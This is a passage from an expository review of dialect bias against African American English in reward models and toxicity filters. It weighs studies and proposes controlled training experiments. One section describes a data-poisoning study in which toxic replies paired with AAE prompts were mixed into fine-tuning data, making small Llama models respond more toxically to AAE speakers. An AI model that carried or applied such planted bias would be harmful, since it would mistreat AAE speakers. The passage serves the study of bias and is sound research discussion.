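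The rules may have produced awkward text that the models scored lower for reasons other than dialect. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated tweets rewritten with the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, although they thought the meaning was well preserved. The human-written texts were mostly tweets, and Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used. The evidence that reward models handle rewritten AAE less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score SAE higher in general.

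All 17 models also gave higher scores to SAE responses when the prompt was in AAE. This could lead a chat model to answer AAE speakers in SAE, but not everyone would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less desirable than one that used SAE.

Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference datasets used to train the models, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. That cause would again be a shortage of AAE data rather than a correlation between dialect and label. For such a correlation to exist, AAE would have to be more common in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones, and the accuracy test can't show whether it was.

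### Experiments that could identify the cause

None of these studies of filters and reward models trained new models on data with different correlations. Steed and colleagues removed pretraining altogether, but this also removes most of what the model has learned about language, so it does not isolate the effect of one association. Their tasks also did not involve dialect.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, came closer to testing this explanation by changing the data used to fine-tune chat models. They mixed AAE prompts paired with toxic or stereotypical replies into a set of ordinary prompts and replies, in proportions from zero to 5 percent. At 5 percent, two small Llama models gave more toxic replies to AAE prompts than to SAE versions of the same prompts.

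This shows that a model can learn to link the dialect with toxic replies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Toxicity did not rise steadily with the proportion of added examples, and in the larger model it was lower with 1 percent than with none. Abbas and colleagues do not describe a comparison set that paired the toxic replies with SAE prompts. They also scored the replies with Detoxify, which tends to rate AAE expressions as more toxic, so replies written in AAE could have raised the scores.

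Similar experiments are possible at the other stages. Abbas and colleagues describe two, though neither was about dialect. In one, changing 0.1 percent of the pretraining data had effects that lasted through later training. In the other, researchers varied the share of altered preference data.

A direct test for preference data could use pairs of equally good responses, one in AAE and one in SAE. Researchers would set the share of pairs in which the SAE response is preferred at 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent, and train a separate reward model at each setting. They would then train a chat model with each reward model and measure how often it flags harmless AAE and SAE tweets. For pretraining, they would keep the amount of AAE constant and vary how often it appears in hostile or insulting text. The preference experiment would need much less compute because it could start from an existing language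 model.
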